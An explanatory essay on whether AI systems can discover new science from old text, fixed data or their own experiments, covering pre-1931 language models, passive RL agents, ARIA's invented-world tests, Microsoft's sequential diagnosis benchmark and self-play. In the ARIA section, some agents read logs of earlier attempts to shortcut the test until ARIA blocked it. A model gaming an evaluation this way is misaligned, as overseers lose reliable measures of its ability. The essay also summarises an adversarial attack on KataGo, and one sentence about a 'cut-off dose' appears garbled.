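### Asking for a discovery from old text

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it finds general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI on known breakthroughs in the same way. The evidence available in Einstein's time was enough for him to find the theory. A model that failed would therefore probably lack something other than experimental data, unless its training text leaves out something Einstein learned from living in the world.

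Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models would fail. Zahavy distinguishes deduction (working out what follows from given premises), induction (finding a general rule in many examples) and abduction (inventing a new explanation). Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few observations for induction and had to leap to new premises, and that language models are structurally unable to make such a leap. If Zahavy is right about Einstein, general relativity is a poor example for Kelly's side of the argument, because physics was held back by a missing idea rather than a lack of data. The claim about language models is harder to accept as a permanent limit, because it describes the models of early 2026, before most of that year's AI proofs of famous conjectures. Mathematics may, however, call for a different kind of leap from physics.

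Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 isn't enough, because its training data includes later discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a model with 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model had to pick which of two rival theories, such as relativity and the older aether theory, reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time when the theories kept their names, but only 48% of the time when neutral labels replaced them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever letters it uses.

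Researchers can also test a model on discoveries made after its training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research problems drawn from 30 papers and found that they did worse on those from papers published after their training cut-off. But the newer papers may be harder, and the models tested include one from January 2025.

### Models that know only the past

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, and then on physics texts. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how Hla used rewards to teach the model to reason about observations that contradict 19th-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

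张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?") that the model occasionally came close to a real discovery. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, an idea similar to Einstein's light quanta. Mostly it failed, producing phrases that sounded like old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

Even the near miss depended partly on hindsight. A physicist in 1900 faced many unexplained results and didn't know which of them would overturn physics. If there were 1,000 candidates, pointing to the right one would give the model about ten bits of information from the future. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, in which a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. This was one of the main ideas behind general relativity, and Einstein didn't have it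 until 1907.

Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) want to find out whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines or the 1942 patent for photocopying, but they report results from an easier test. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, Talkie saw a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models improved slowly as they grew.

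Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same design and amount of computing as Talkie, but on modern web text. Talkie did worse on standard tests, but the gap roughly halved when they left out questions that someone in 1930 could not have answered. Poor scanning may explain some of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, they found that with the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

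A third model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the others on multiple-choice questions from school science exams and on describing and dating historical events from before their cut-offs.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Harder school science questions | Past events recalled |
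|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% | Not tested |

Most of the science questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The basic version of Hla's model did no better. Unfamiliar modern wording may explain part of its poor score, but its failure to find quantum theory is very weak evidence about whether the physics of 1900 contained enough clues.

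### Leaks from the future

These models also contain information from after their cutoff dates. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, yet Talkie still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to judge Talkie's answers while training it to hold a conversation, which introduced modern habits. After this stage, an earlier version answered in lists. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* acknowledges that Hla's standard model was trained on some text from after 1900, and introduces a version with stricter filtering. Hla also made *GPT-1905*, which was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text ending just before Einstein published special relativity.

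Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a cataloguing problem. Libraries often date a journal by its first issue, so if a journal started before 1913, volumes from decades later can end up in the training data.

Leaks are hard to measure in a weak model. Luo and colleagues found that at most 1% of later events leaked into any model's answers, but a model that recalls only 6% of the events it should know could also fail to recall many later events that were in its training data. Another common check is whether a model predicts descriptions of events less well when the events fall after its cut-off date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which built a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cut-off, found that predictions also got worse for later events in a model whose training collection contained the test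 text, so this pattern doesn't prove that a cut-off is clean.

Even a small leak could greatly affect a test of discovery. A single popular article about curved space might be enough for a model to pass, so anyone claiming success would have to show that the training text contained no such article.

Larger models would make failures more informative, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that better methods might get more out of the same text. Still, today's theorem-proving models are much more capable than ChatGPT was then, and nobody knows how to build one from pre-1911 text alone.

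Simulated data avoids the problem of leaks. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all followed Newton's laws. The model came up with a different wrong law of gravity for each system, even though Newton's would have explained them all. This learner was therefore limited by how it learned rather than by a lack of data.

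### Answers already in the record

Old data may contain the answer to a question that people have failed to settle for decades or centuries. One example comes from elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of securing messages and digital signatures. The US National Security Agency supplied "seed" numbers for a standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. In 2023 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a reward for working out their source.

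An NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so searchers tried phrases. If the seeds instead came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, even a perfect search of phrases would fail because the true origin was not among the searchers' hypotheses. The learner who wrongly assumed a cut-off dose had the same problem.

Once someone thought of the clock, the rest would be calculation. If the clock counted seconds and the date was uncertain by ten years, a computer could quickly try all of the roughly 315 million possible starting values. Each seed is 160 bits long, so the chance that any wrong starting value would produce a given seed by accident is less than one in $10^{39}$. A match would therefore settle the question without confirmation from anyone at the NSA.

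Historical ciphers are similar. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) describes using two new AI models, GPT-6 and Opus 5.5, to decode 17th-century letters.

The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in the 1940s how much text a codebreaker needs before only one solution is likely to make sense. In a simple cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, there are $26!$ possible keys, or about 88 bits of uncertainty. English is so predictable that each letter of a message removes about 3.2 bits of it. The message therefore has to be about

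$$\frac{88}{3.2} \approx 28$$

letters long. Real diplomatic and military ciphers often used hundreds of code numbers and need much more text, but the principle is the same. With enough text, every wrong key produces nonsense, so the solver can recognise the right one without asking the sender. In the apple video, by contrast, the wrong laws of gravity produce the same picture as the right one.

Breen, a historian, writes that AI suits problems that experts have already identified, where the data is fully digitised and, most importantly, someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed answer. Historians are now trying AI on broader questions too. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, reports that OpenAI's newest model can research open historical problems from start to finish and form its own hypotheses. Such answers may be harder to check than a deciphered letter,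 since several accounts can fit the surviving documents. If the document that would decide between them has been destroyed, an AI can't recover it by thinking longer.

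## Controlled experiments: acting against watching, and choosing experiments

When a learner fails on old records, it is often unclear whether the records were too poor or the learner needed to act for itself. A controlled experiment can distinguish these explanations by giving two learners the same data and letting only one act.

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein compared acting with watching in kittens. They reared the kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked while the other rode in a carrier that moved with it, so both saw much the same scenes. They then placed the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides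 apart.

Held and Hein concluded that an animal must move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight. In a 1970 follow-up that supported this conclusion, kittens saw with one eye while they walked and with the other while they rode. They later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other, so timidity or weakness alone could not explain the failure.

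However, the original result was hard to repeat. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the riders had paid less attention. They showed toy cars to kittens that could not walk around, and these kittens learned to judge depth. Controlling their own movement may therefore have helped the walking kittens mainly by giving them a reason to look.

Researchers can feed two identical software learners the same data in the same order, whereas nobody can make two kittens see and attend to exactly the same things.

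### Two agents and one record of play

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a machine version of the kitten experiment. They named it "tandem" learning after the tandem bicycle, on which both riders travel the same road but only the front one steers.

Their agents learned to play Atari video games. Each agent was a neural network that estimated $Q(s,a)$, the total future score to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one in order to explore. In the basic form of this method, each training step moves the estimate towards

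$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the score the agent gains, $s'$ is the situation it reaches next, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later points less weight. The formula uses the network's own estimate for $s'$ as part of the target for the present situation, which researchers call bootstrapping.

In each pair, the active agent played for 200 million steps and learned from records of its recent play. The passive agent had the same design, but its network started from different random settings. It trained on the same records in the same order and played only when the researchers tested it. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agents generally did not learn to play well, even though the same records were enough for the active ones. Ostrovski and colleagues found the same pattern in several simpler control tasks and with a different type of agent.

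The two networks started from different random settings, which might have put the passive agent at a disadvantage because the records suited the other network. Ostrovski and colleagues removed this difference in a "forked" version of the experiment. They trained one agent for part of the usual time and then copied it exactly. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy kept learning from the original's play.

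The copy often started out playing nearly as well as possible, and its data came from an agent that played exactly as it did. Yet passive training soon made its performance collapse in all but the easiest games. When the copy instead learned from a fixed set of past play that included games from several stages of the original's training, its performance fell more slowly.

### Why the passive agents failed

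Suppose a game offers three actions in some situation: left is worth 10 points, staying still 6 and right 5. The active agent has learned to go left, so nearly all the records show it going left. The passive agent correctly learns that left is worth 10. It has few examples of the other actions, so its network estimates their values from similar situations and wrongly puts staying still at 12.

When the researchers test the passive agent, it stays still every time and gets 6. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would also stay still, but it would lower its estimate after getting 6. The passive agent's choices don't affect its data, so it may never see enough evidence to correct the mistake.

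Random exploration by the active agent provides little of this evidence. If that agent acts at random 1% of the time and has 18 possible actions, it takes a particular inferior action about once in 1,800 steps.

Mistakes also lead to more mistakes. An agent that moves its paddle slightly too late can end up in a position the active agent never reached, where its estimates may be even worse.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one part of the set-up at a time:

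| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It trained towards targets that the active agent had calculated | It still failed in all but the easiest games |
| The active agent took more random actions | It came closer to the active agent |
| It learned from a larger stock of past play | It fell behind more slowly |
| It trained more on the same data | It got worse |
| It shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network | It did as well as the active agent |
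| 10–20% of its training data came from its own play | It did much better |
| Half of its training data came from its own play | It did as well as the active agent |

Bootstrapping can spread one wrong estimate to many others, but it isn't the main cause of the passive agent's failure. With the first change in the table, the passive agent received exactly the same targets as the active one and still usually failed to learn. Bootstrapping did make the errors larger. In about 12 of the 57 games, the ordinary passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

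Ostrovski and colleagues blame narrow data combined with a network that generalises wrongly from it. The active and passive agents tended to agree on the value of the action the active agent usually took, but less on the value of the alternatives. After 100 million steps, the two agents disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of situations on average.

A moderate share of self-generated data can therefore help a lot, because it shows the consequences of the actions that the agent wrongly prefers. In the example, the passive agent would stay still on its first attempt and learn something it could not learn from thousands of records of going left. The 10–20% is a share of the training data, though, and Ostrovski and colleagues did not work out how little play would be enough to produce it. They also studied games, where another million steps require only computing time, whereas a medical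 system that had to learn from its own mistakes would need patients.

### What has changed for fixed data

The tandem agents normally learned from only the last million steps of play. In 2020 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues had obtained much better results from fixed data by using all 200 million steps of an agent's training. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that their agents did worse because their dataset was smaller. A record of an agent's whole training also includes its early mistakes, which show what happens after bad actions.

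Researchers have also developed learners that handle gaps in their data more cautiously, either by avoiding actions that the records rarely show or by lowering their estimates for those actions. In the example, a learner that took five points off every unfamiliar action would value staying still at 7 and would correctly go left. But if staying still had really been worth 12, the same caution would have made it miss the better action. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed data unless it has strong safeguards or built-in assumptions, as cautious learners do.

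Another approach drops the estimates of value and trains a network to imitate the recorded actions. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes several forms of this approach. In one, a network learns to imitate games together with their final scores, so that users can later ask it for a high-scoring game. Michael Laskin and colleagues showed that passive imitation can also teach a network a method of learning, which it then uses to improve its play when tested.

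Laskin's result suggests that an agent could use passive data to learn a method of learning, then use that method to find out things the data does not contain.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to do science by reading about other people's experiments. Their main test used five variables, A to E. The causal links between them, the strengths of those links and the amount of noise changed in every episode.

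Each episode had two phases. In the first, the agent had five steps to experiment, enough to set each variable once and see how the others responded. In the second, it received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and its reward depended on how high E was after it acted. To do well, it had to use what it had learned in the first phase.

During training, the agent learned to predict the actions of an expert program and took no actions itself. The program set each variable in turn, worked out the links between them and then took the best action. In these episodes, D never affected E, directly or through other variables, but the two could be correlated because something else affected both.

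The researchers then let the agent act for itself in episodes where E depended mostly on D. An agent that had memorised which variables mattered for E would have ignored D. The network's design did not help it apply what it had learned about A and B to D and E, because each variable had its own input and its own action.

The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four simpler rules. One repeated whichever experiment had produced the highest value of the goal variable, and another picked the experiment that had changed the goal variable most, reversing it if the change was a decrease. The other two relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the best possible ones more closely than they matched any of these rules. A further test confirmed that the agent had to intervene in the new episodes rather than just watch the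 variables.

Setting every variable is impractical when there are many. A second experiment had ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, and the agent received a list of those five. The researchers kept some of the 252 possible combinations of five out of the training data. When the agent later encountered these combinations, it quickly learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the others alone.

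However, the agent did not have to work out which variables were relevant. The expert it imitated set one variable at a time, which Lampinen and colleagues note is not the most efficient strategy, and imitation gave the agent no reason to look for a better one.

### Explanations and language models

In a more complex test, an agent saw pictures of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features determined the reward, but the agent wasn't told which. If it was shape, for example, the agent had to pick the object with a unique shape. The agent had a "magic wand" that could change an object's features, so it could make one object unique in shape, pick it and see whether it got a reward. After three such trials, it lost the wand and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different way.

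Agents learned this task from passive data and could apply what they learned to new combinations of features. They learned much better if they also had to predict explanations of what had happened, such as that shape was the hidden feature and this object was the only square one.

Explanations could even resolve an ambiguity in the training data. In another version, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. When these unique features later belonged to different objects, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape.

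Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described the objects in words and gave the model four worked examples. The hidden feature in these examples was always one of two, such as colour or shape, and the test used the third feature. Chinchilla could solve the new problem only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

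This test of experimenting was easier than it may sound, because Chinchilla chose from a list of possible actions and the researchers had picked examples that worked well on the two familiar features. But Chinchilla is far weaker than today's models, so its difficulties are little evidence of what current ones can do.

Pearl has used the distinction between seeing and doing to argue that a system fitted only to observed data can't reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a language model's training text also contains reports of interventions, such as scientific papers and accounts of how someone debugged a program.

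Lampinen and colleagues caution that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that the agent could choose from only a few experiments. The networks also had exactly the right number of inputs and outputs for the task. They expect systems that also train on the results of their own actions to experiment more reliably, and do not suggest that passive learning works as well as active learning.

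### How both results can be true

The passive agents in the two studies had to learn different things. The Atari agent had to finish training with accurate estimates of every action's value, because it could not learn further during testing. Lampinen's agent had to learn a procedure. It discovered each new set of causal links by experimenting during the test, so its knowledge of those links came from acting even though its training was passive.

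The data was also more helpful in Lampinen's study. The expert set every variable in every episode, and the agent never ran out of new episodes to learn from. By contrast, an expert Atari player rarely makes the mistakes whose results a learner would need to see. Lampinen's episodes were also short, so one error had little time to lead to another.

Imitation probably explains part of the difference. An agent that copies an expert doesn't need to know what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Ostrovski and colleagues found that training the passive agent to copy the active network's estimates directly made the gap between the two much smaller, and closed it completely in some games but not in others.

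Imitation does not always produce a good experimenter. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Eliza Kosoy and colleagues in which pure imitation did poorly on a related causal task. A more elaborate method did somewhat better, but only when the researchers forced it to explore.

A system could therefore learn much about how to experiment from existing text, but would still need contact with a particular process to find out how that process works. Published papers are a less complete source than Lampinen's expert, because scientists often leave out failed attempts and why they tried one experiment before another. Laboratory notebooks might be more useful than the papers based on them.

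### Discovering invented laws

Choosing an experiment is a different skill from carrying it out. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test of both. ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, wanted to know whether language models could discover rules they had never read about. It built a system named Albert and placed it in five virtual worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world had about five hidden rules, completely different from those on Earth. ARIA has kept the details secret so that they don't end up in future models' training data.

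Albert consists of a language model in several roles. An "explorer" makes some initial observations with the world's three to six instruments. A "theorist" then proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each. A "director" picks the most useful hypothesis to test, and a "technician" carries out the experiment. The last three steps repeat until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. The director has to judge which experiment will be most informative without calculating expected information gain.

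ARIA tested models from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT families, and reported large gains over the six months to June 2026. The best results came from two recent models with different strengths:

| World | Rules found by GPT-5.5 | Rules found by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | All five | Two |
| Ecology | At most three of five | At most three of five |
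| Genetics | At most three of five | At most three of five |
| Physics | At most three of five | At most three of five |

If each world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. There were rules in ecology, genetics and physics that no model found. The large difference in chemistry suggests that skill at experimenting doesn't carry over evenly from one subject to another.

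The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model with a 30% chance of finding all the rules in one run would have about a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. ARIA also didn't penalize wrong rules, so a model could add speculative ones without lowering its score. A working scientist has only one set of results and can lose years to a false rule. But ARIA gave no credit for partly correct rules, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

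Invented laws are a good way to separate experimenting from remembering, because no textbook contains them. But every world in ARIA is completely observable and comes with instruments that can reveal its rules. Researchers who study ageing don't know whether they are measuring the right things, or whether anyone has invented the instrument they need. The experiments also ran as fast as the software allowed, so the results don't show how long a similar investigation would take with real cells. ARIA also warns that worlds built with help from AI models may happen to suit AI models.

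Clark's heating test comes closer to these difficulties. It gives an agent only four more experiments and a simulator that may be wrong, so the agent has to decide what to measure and whether to trust the simulator.

### Experiments that cost something

Albert could run as many experiments in the five worlds as it had time for. In ARIA's other test, the Alloy Benchmark, each experiment reduced the final score. Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into a material with the highest possible quality, with a maximum of 100. The compounds interacted in unexpected ways. Testing every pair in just one proportion would take 780 experiments.

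If each experiment deducted 0.2 points from the score, a material of quality 95 found after 100 experiments would score 75, while one of quality 85 found after 20 would score 81. An agent therefore has to judge when another experiment is no longer worth the deduction.

ARIA gave Albert different kinds of help and ran each version 50 times with each of four models. In the simplest version, the language model designed its experiments directly. In others, it could write and run its own programs, including programs that searched for the best mixture, or keep notes from earlier runs on good strategies but not on the answers themselves. ARIA also compared these versions with a search program that its staff had written with a coding tool after studying the problem.

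The extra help made surprisingly little difference to the scores. Programs sometimes gave Albert a useful way to search, but at other times Albert spent a long time debugging them or built a far more elaborate search than it needed. Versions with similar scores could take very different amounts of time. In a real laboratory, where each experiment might take a day, avoiding one experiment would often be worth a few extra hours of computing. ARIA's results suggest that the models did not reliably use extra computing to avoid experiments.

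In early runs, some agents tried to read logs from previous attempts for clues when they could see them, which took less effort than running an experiment. ARIA blocked this because it would have spoiled the test, but it accepts that old logs are useful evidence and that using them was reasonable. A human scientist would waste effort by repeating an experiment without checking whether a colleague had already done it. But reading logs makes it harder to measure how well a system experiments, since a high score may come from another attempt's results.

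### Choosing medical tests

Doctors choose what to observe by asking questions and ordering tests, and they use each result to decide what to do next. Most tests of medical AI leave out these choices by presenting all the facts at once. Dominic King, who leads health work at Microsoft AI, objects that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

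In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that restores the choice of what to investigate. They took 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and showed the AI or physician only a few sentences about each patient. To learn more, the AI or physician had to ask a specific question or order a specific test. A language model with the full case file acted as a "gatekeeper" and revealed only the information requested. The AI or physician could give a diagnosis only once, but chose when to give it.

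Microsoft's system for this task, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities. Another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it. A fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks for errors.

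A learner that only tries to separate its three leading diagnoses may never order the test that would reveal a fourth. The doctor who argues against the others provides some protection against this problem of the missing hypothesis. The protection is only partial, because the same language model plays every role and may overlook the same disease in all of them.

A larger version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the 304 difficult cases. Physicians were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

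These figures reflect both medical knowledge and skill at choosing tests. Very hard cases often involve rare diseases, which a language model may have read about and a general physician may never have seen. Access to references alone raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points. Microsoft also compared its system with individual physicians, but a hospital would normally bring in specialists for such cases.

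A comparison in the 2025 version of the study separates the two better, because it uses the same language model, OpenAI's o3, with and without MAI-DxO:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

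With MAI-DxO, o3 spent 69% less than without it, although it had the same medical knowledge and was right about equally often. This is the clearest sign that choosing tests more carefully can replace a large amount of data. GPT-4o spent slightly more than o3 with MAI-DxO and was right much less often, so choosing tests carefully does not make up for everything a weaker model lacks. The last row shows that further accuracy quickly becomes expensive, since MAI-DxO had to spend about three times as much to gain another 5.6 percentage points.

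The newest 56 cases help rule out that o3 had memorised the answers. Nori and colleagues set these cases aside while they developed the system, and the journal published many of them after the models' training ended.

### What a recorded patient leaves out

A case report contains only the tests that the original doctors ordered. At first, when someone asked for a different test, the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available. Nori and colleagues noticed that this gave away which tests had mattered and discouraged reasonable alternatives, so they had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, without revealing that it was invented.

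Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, including invented ones. They flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given away the diagnosis. But an invented result is based on what a language model has learned about medicine and adds no observation of the patient. The gatekeeper also had the final diagnosis in its file, so it might invent a textbook result where the real patient would have had a misleading one. That would make an unusual line of investigation look more reliable than it is.

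The recorded cases also leave out most of the consequences of testing. A biopsy can cause bleeding, and a laboratory may need weeks to grow a culture while the patient gets worse. Nori and colleagues use price as a rough stand-in for such burdens, counting $300 for each visit and using an American health system's 2023 prices for tests. But price is a poor measure of waiting time, because a cheap test with a slow result can delay a diagnosis far more than an expensive scan. The simulated results arrived immediately, so the study can't show how much sooner a real patient would get a diagnosis.

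Every case in the journal also has an accepted diagnosis, and the score depends on reaching it, but some real patients recover or die without a diagnosis. A system that orders fewer tests might also miss a second illness that nobody was looking for, and its score would not drop if the case report didn't mention that illness.

Correct diagnoses do not guarantee better health, since patients also need the right treatment at the right time. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians and, KSL reports, test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. Microsoft has not given a start date, according to EconoTimes.

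## The record in games, mathematics, code and AI research

Microsoft's medical benchmark can score answers only on cases where doctors have already settled the diagnosis. In games, mathematical proofs and computer programs, a computer can check answers to new questions, so a system can make its own practice material. The system attempts a problem many times, a verifier rejects the wrong attempts, and the system trains on the rest. It then repeats the process with a better chance of success.

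The loop needs only occasional successes. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. After training on its successes, it may solve that problem half the time, and it may begin to succeed often enough to train on problems it used to solve one time in a thousand. But if it never succeeds, the verifier rejects every attempt and the model has nothing to train on. A supply of problems the model can sometimes solve therefore matters almost as much as the verifier.

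### Games

In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that started with only the rules and played at random. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. A neural network guided this search by estimating which moves were promising and who was winning, and the search usually found better moves than the network's first guess. The network then trained to reduce

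$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the result the network predicted. For each possible move $a$, $\pi_a$ is how strongly the search favoured it and $p_a$ is the probability the network gave it. The first part teaches the network from the verifier, since the rules decide who won. The second part teaches it to reach immediately the conclusions that previously took a long search. A better network then improves the next search.

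After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games between human experts. That network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

A later, stronger version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. (On this scale, a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven.) Even after training, the network had learned only part of what search could find.

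Even with a perfect verifier, the data a system generates for itself can miss important situations. KataGo, another superhuman Go program, also learned mainly by playing itself. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues began training programs to beat it, and one won more than 97% of its games by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo treated as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 games out of 15 against a similar program. KataGo had trained with the correct rules, but playing itself had taught it too little about such positions.

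### Problems a model sets itself

Unlike a Go program, which gets a new problem with every move, a language model usually depends on people to write its problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write the problems and solve them. Each problem has a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For example, the model might see a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and have to predict its output for the list 3, 1, 3, which is 1, 3. It might instead have to find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the program to find the right answer and check the model's.

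The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of its own attempts that succeed, the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model earns 0.875 for setting a problem it solves in one attempt out of eight, 0.125 for one it solves in seven, and nothing for one it solves in all eight or none. This pushes it to set problems just within its reach, so it has to set harder ones as it improves.

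Three programming models of different sizes gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average, with the largest model gaining the most. The method's best overall score was 1.8 points higher than those of earlier models trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. Although all the practice was in programming, mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for one model and 15.2 for another.

The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. The models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, including a lot of mathematics. Running short programs gives no information about the mathematical problems in the test, so the practice probably taught the models to make better use of what they had already learned.

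Yang Yue and colleagues tested this explanation in 2025 on models trained with verifiers on problems supplied by people, the more usual method. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more when each had hundreds. In these cases, training had made good answers more frequent without expanding the range of problems the models could solve, much like the "sharpening" that Huang and colleagues describe.

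That result applies to the training methods and models of early 2025, and longer training might do more. Self-play in Go clearly went further, since AlphaGo Zero's first network played at random and would almost never have produced a strong game by luck. The system became strong through many small improvements, each within reach of the one before.

R-Zero, a successor to Absolute Zero from later in 2025, shows how much the verifier contributes. One copy of a model sets mathematical problems and another solves them. With no program to check the answers, R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The models still improved over three rounds, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%.

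### Mathematics

A proof checker gives mathematics a verifier about as reliable as the rules of Go. People or AI systems write out every step of a proof in the language of Lean, the best-known checker, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the ones before.

This reliability matters most on hard problems, where nearly all attempts are wrong. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that the verifier mistakenly accepts. If it accepts every right one, the share of accepted attempts that are right is

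$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If one attempted proof in a thousand is right, a referee who accepts only 1% of wrong proofs will accept about ten wrong ones for every right one, and a model trained on the accepted proofs would learn mostly from wrong ones. If the referee accepts no wrong proofs ($f = 0$), every accepted proof is right, however rare right proofs are.

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the loop used in games to mathematical proofs. It trained on about 80 million statements that another model had translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, and learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of each and trained on them for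 days before solving the original.

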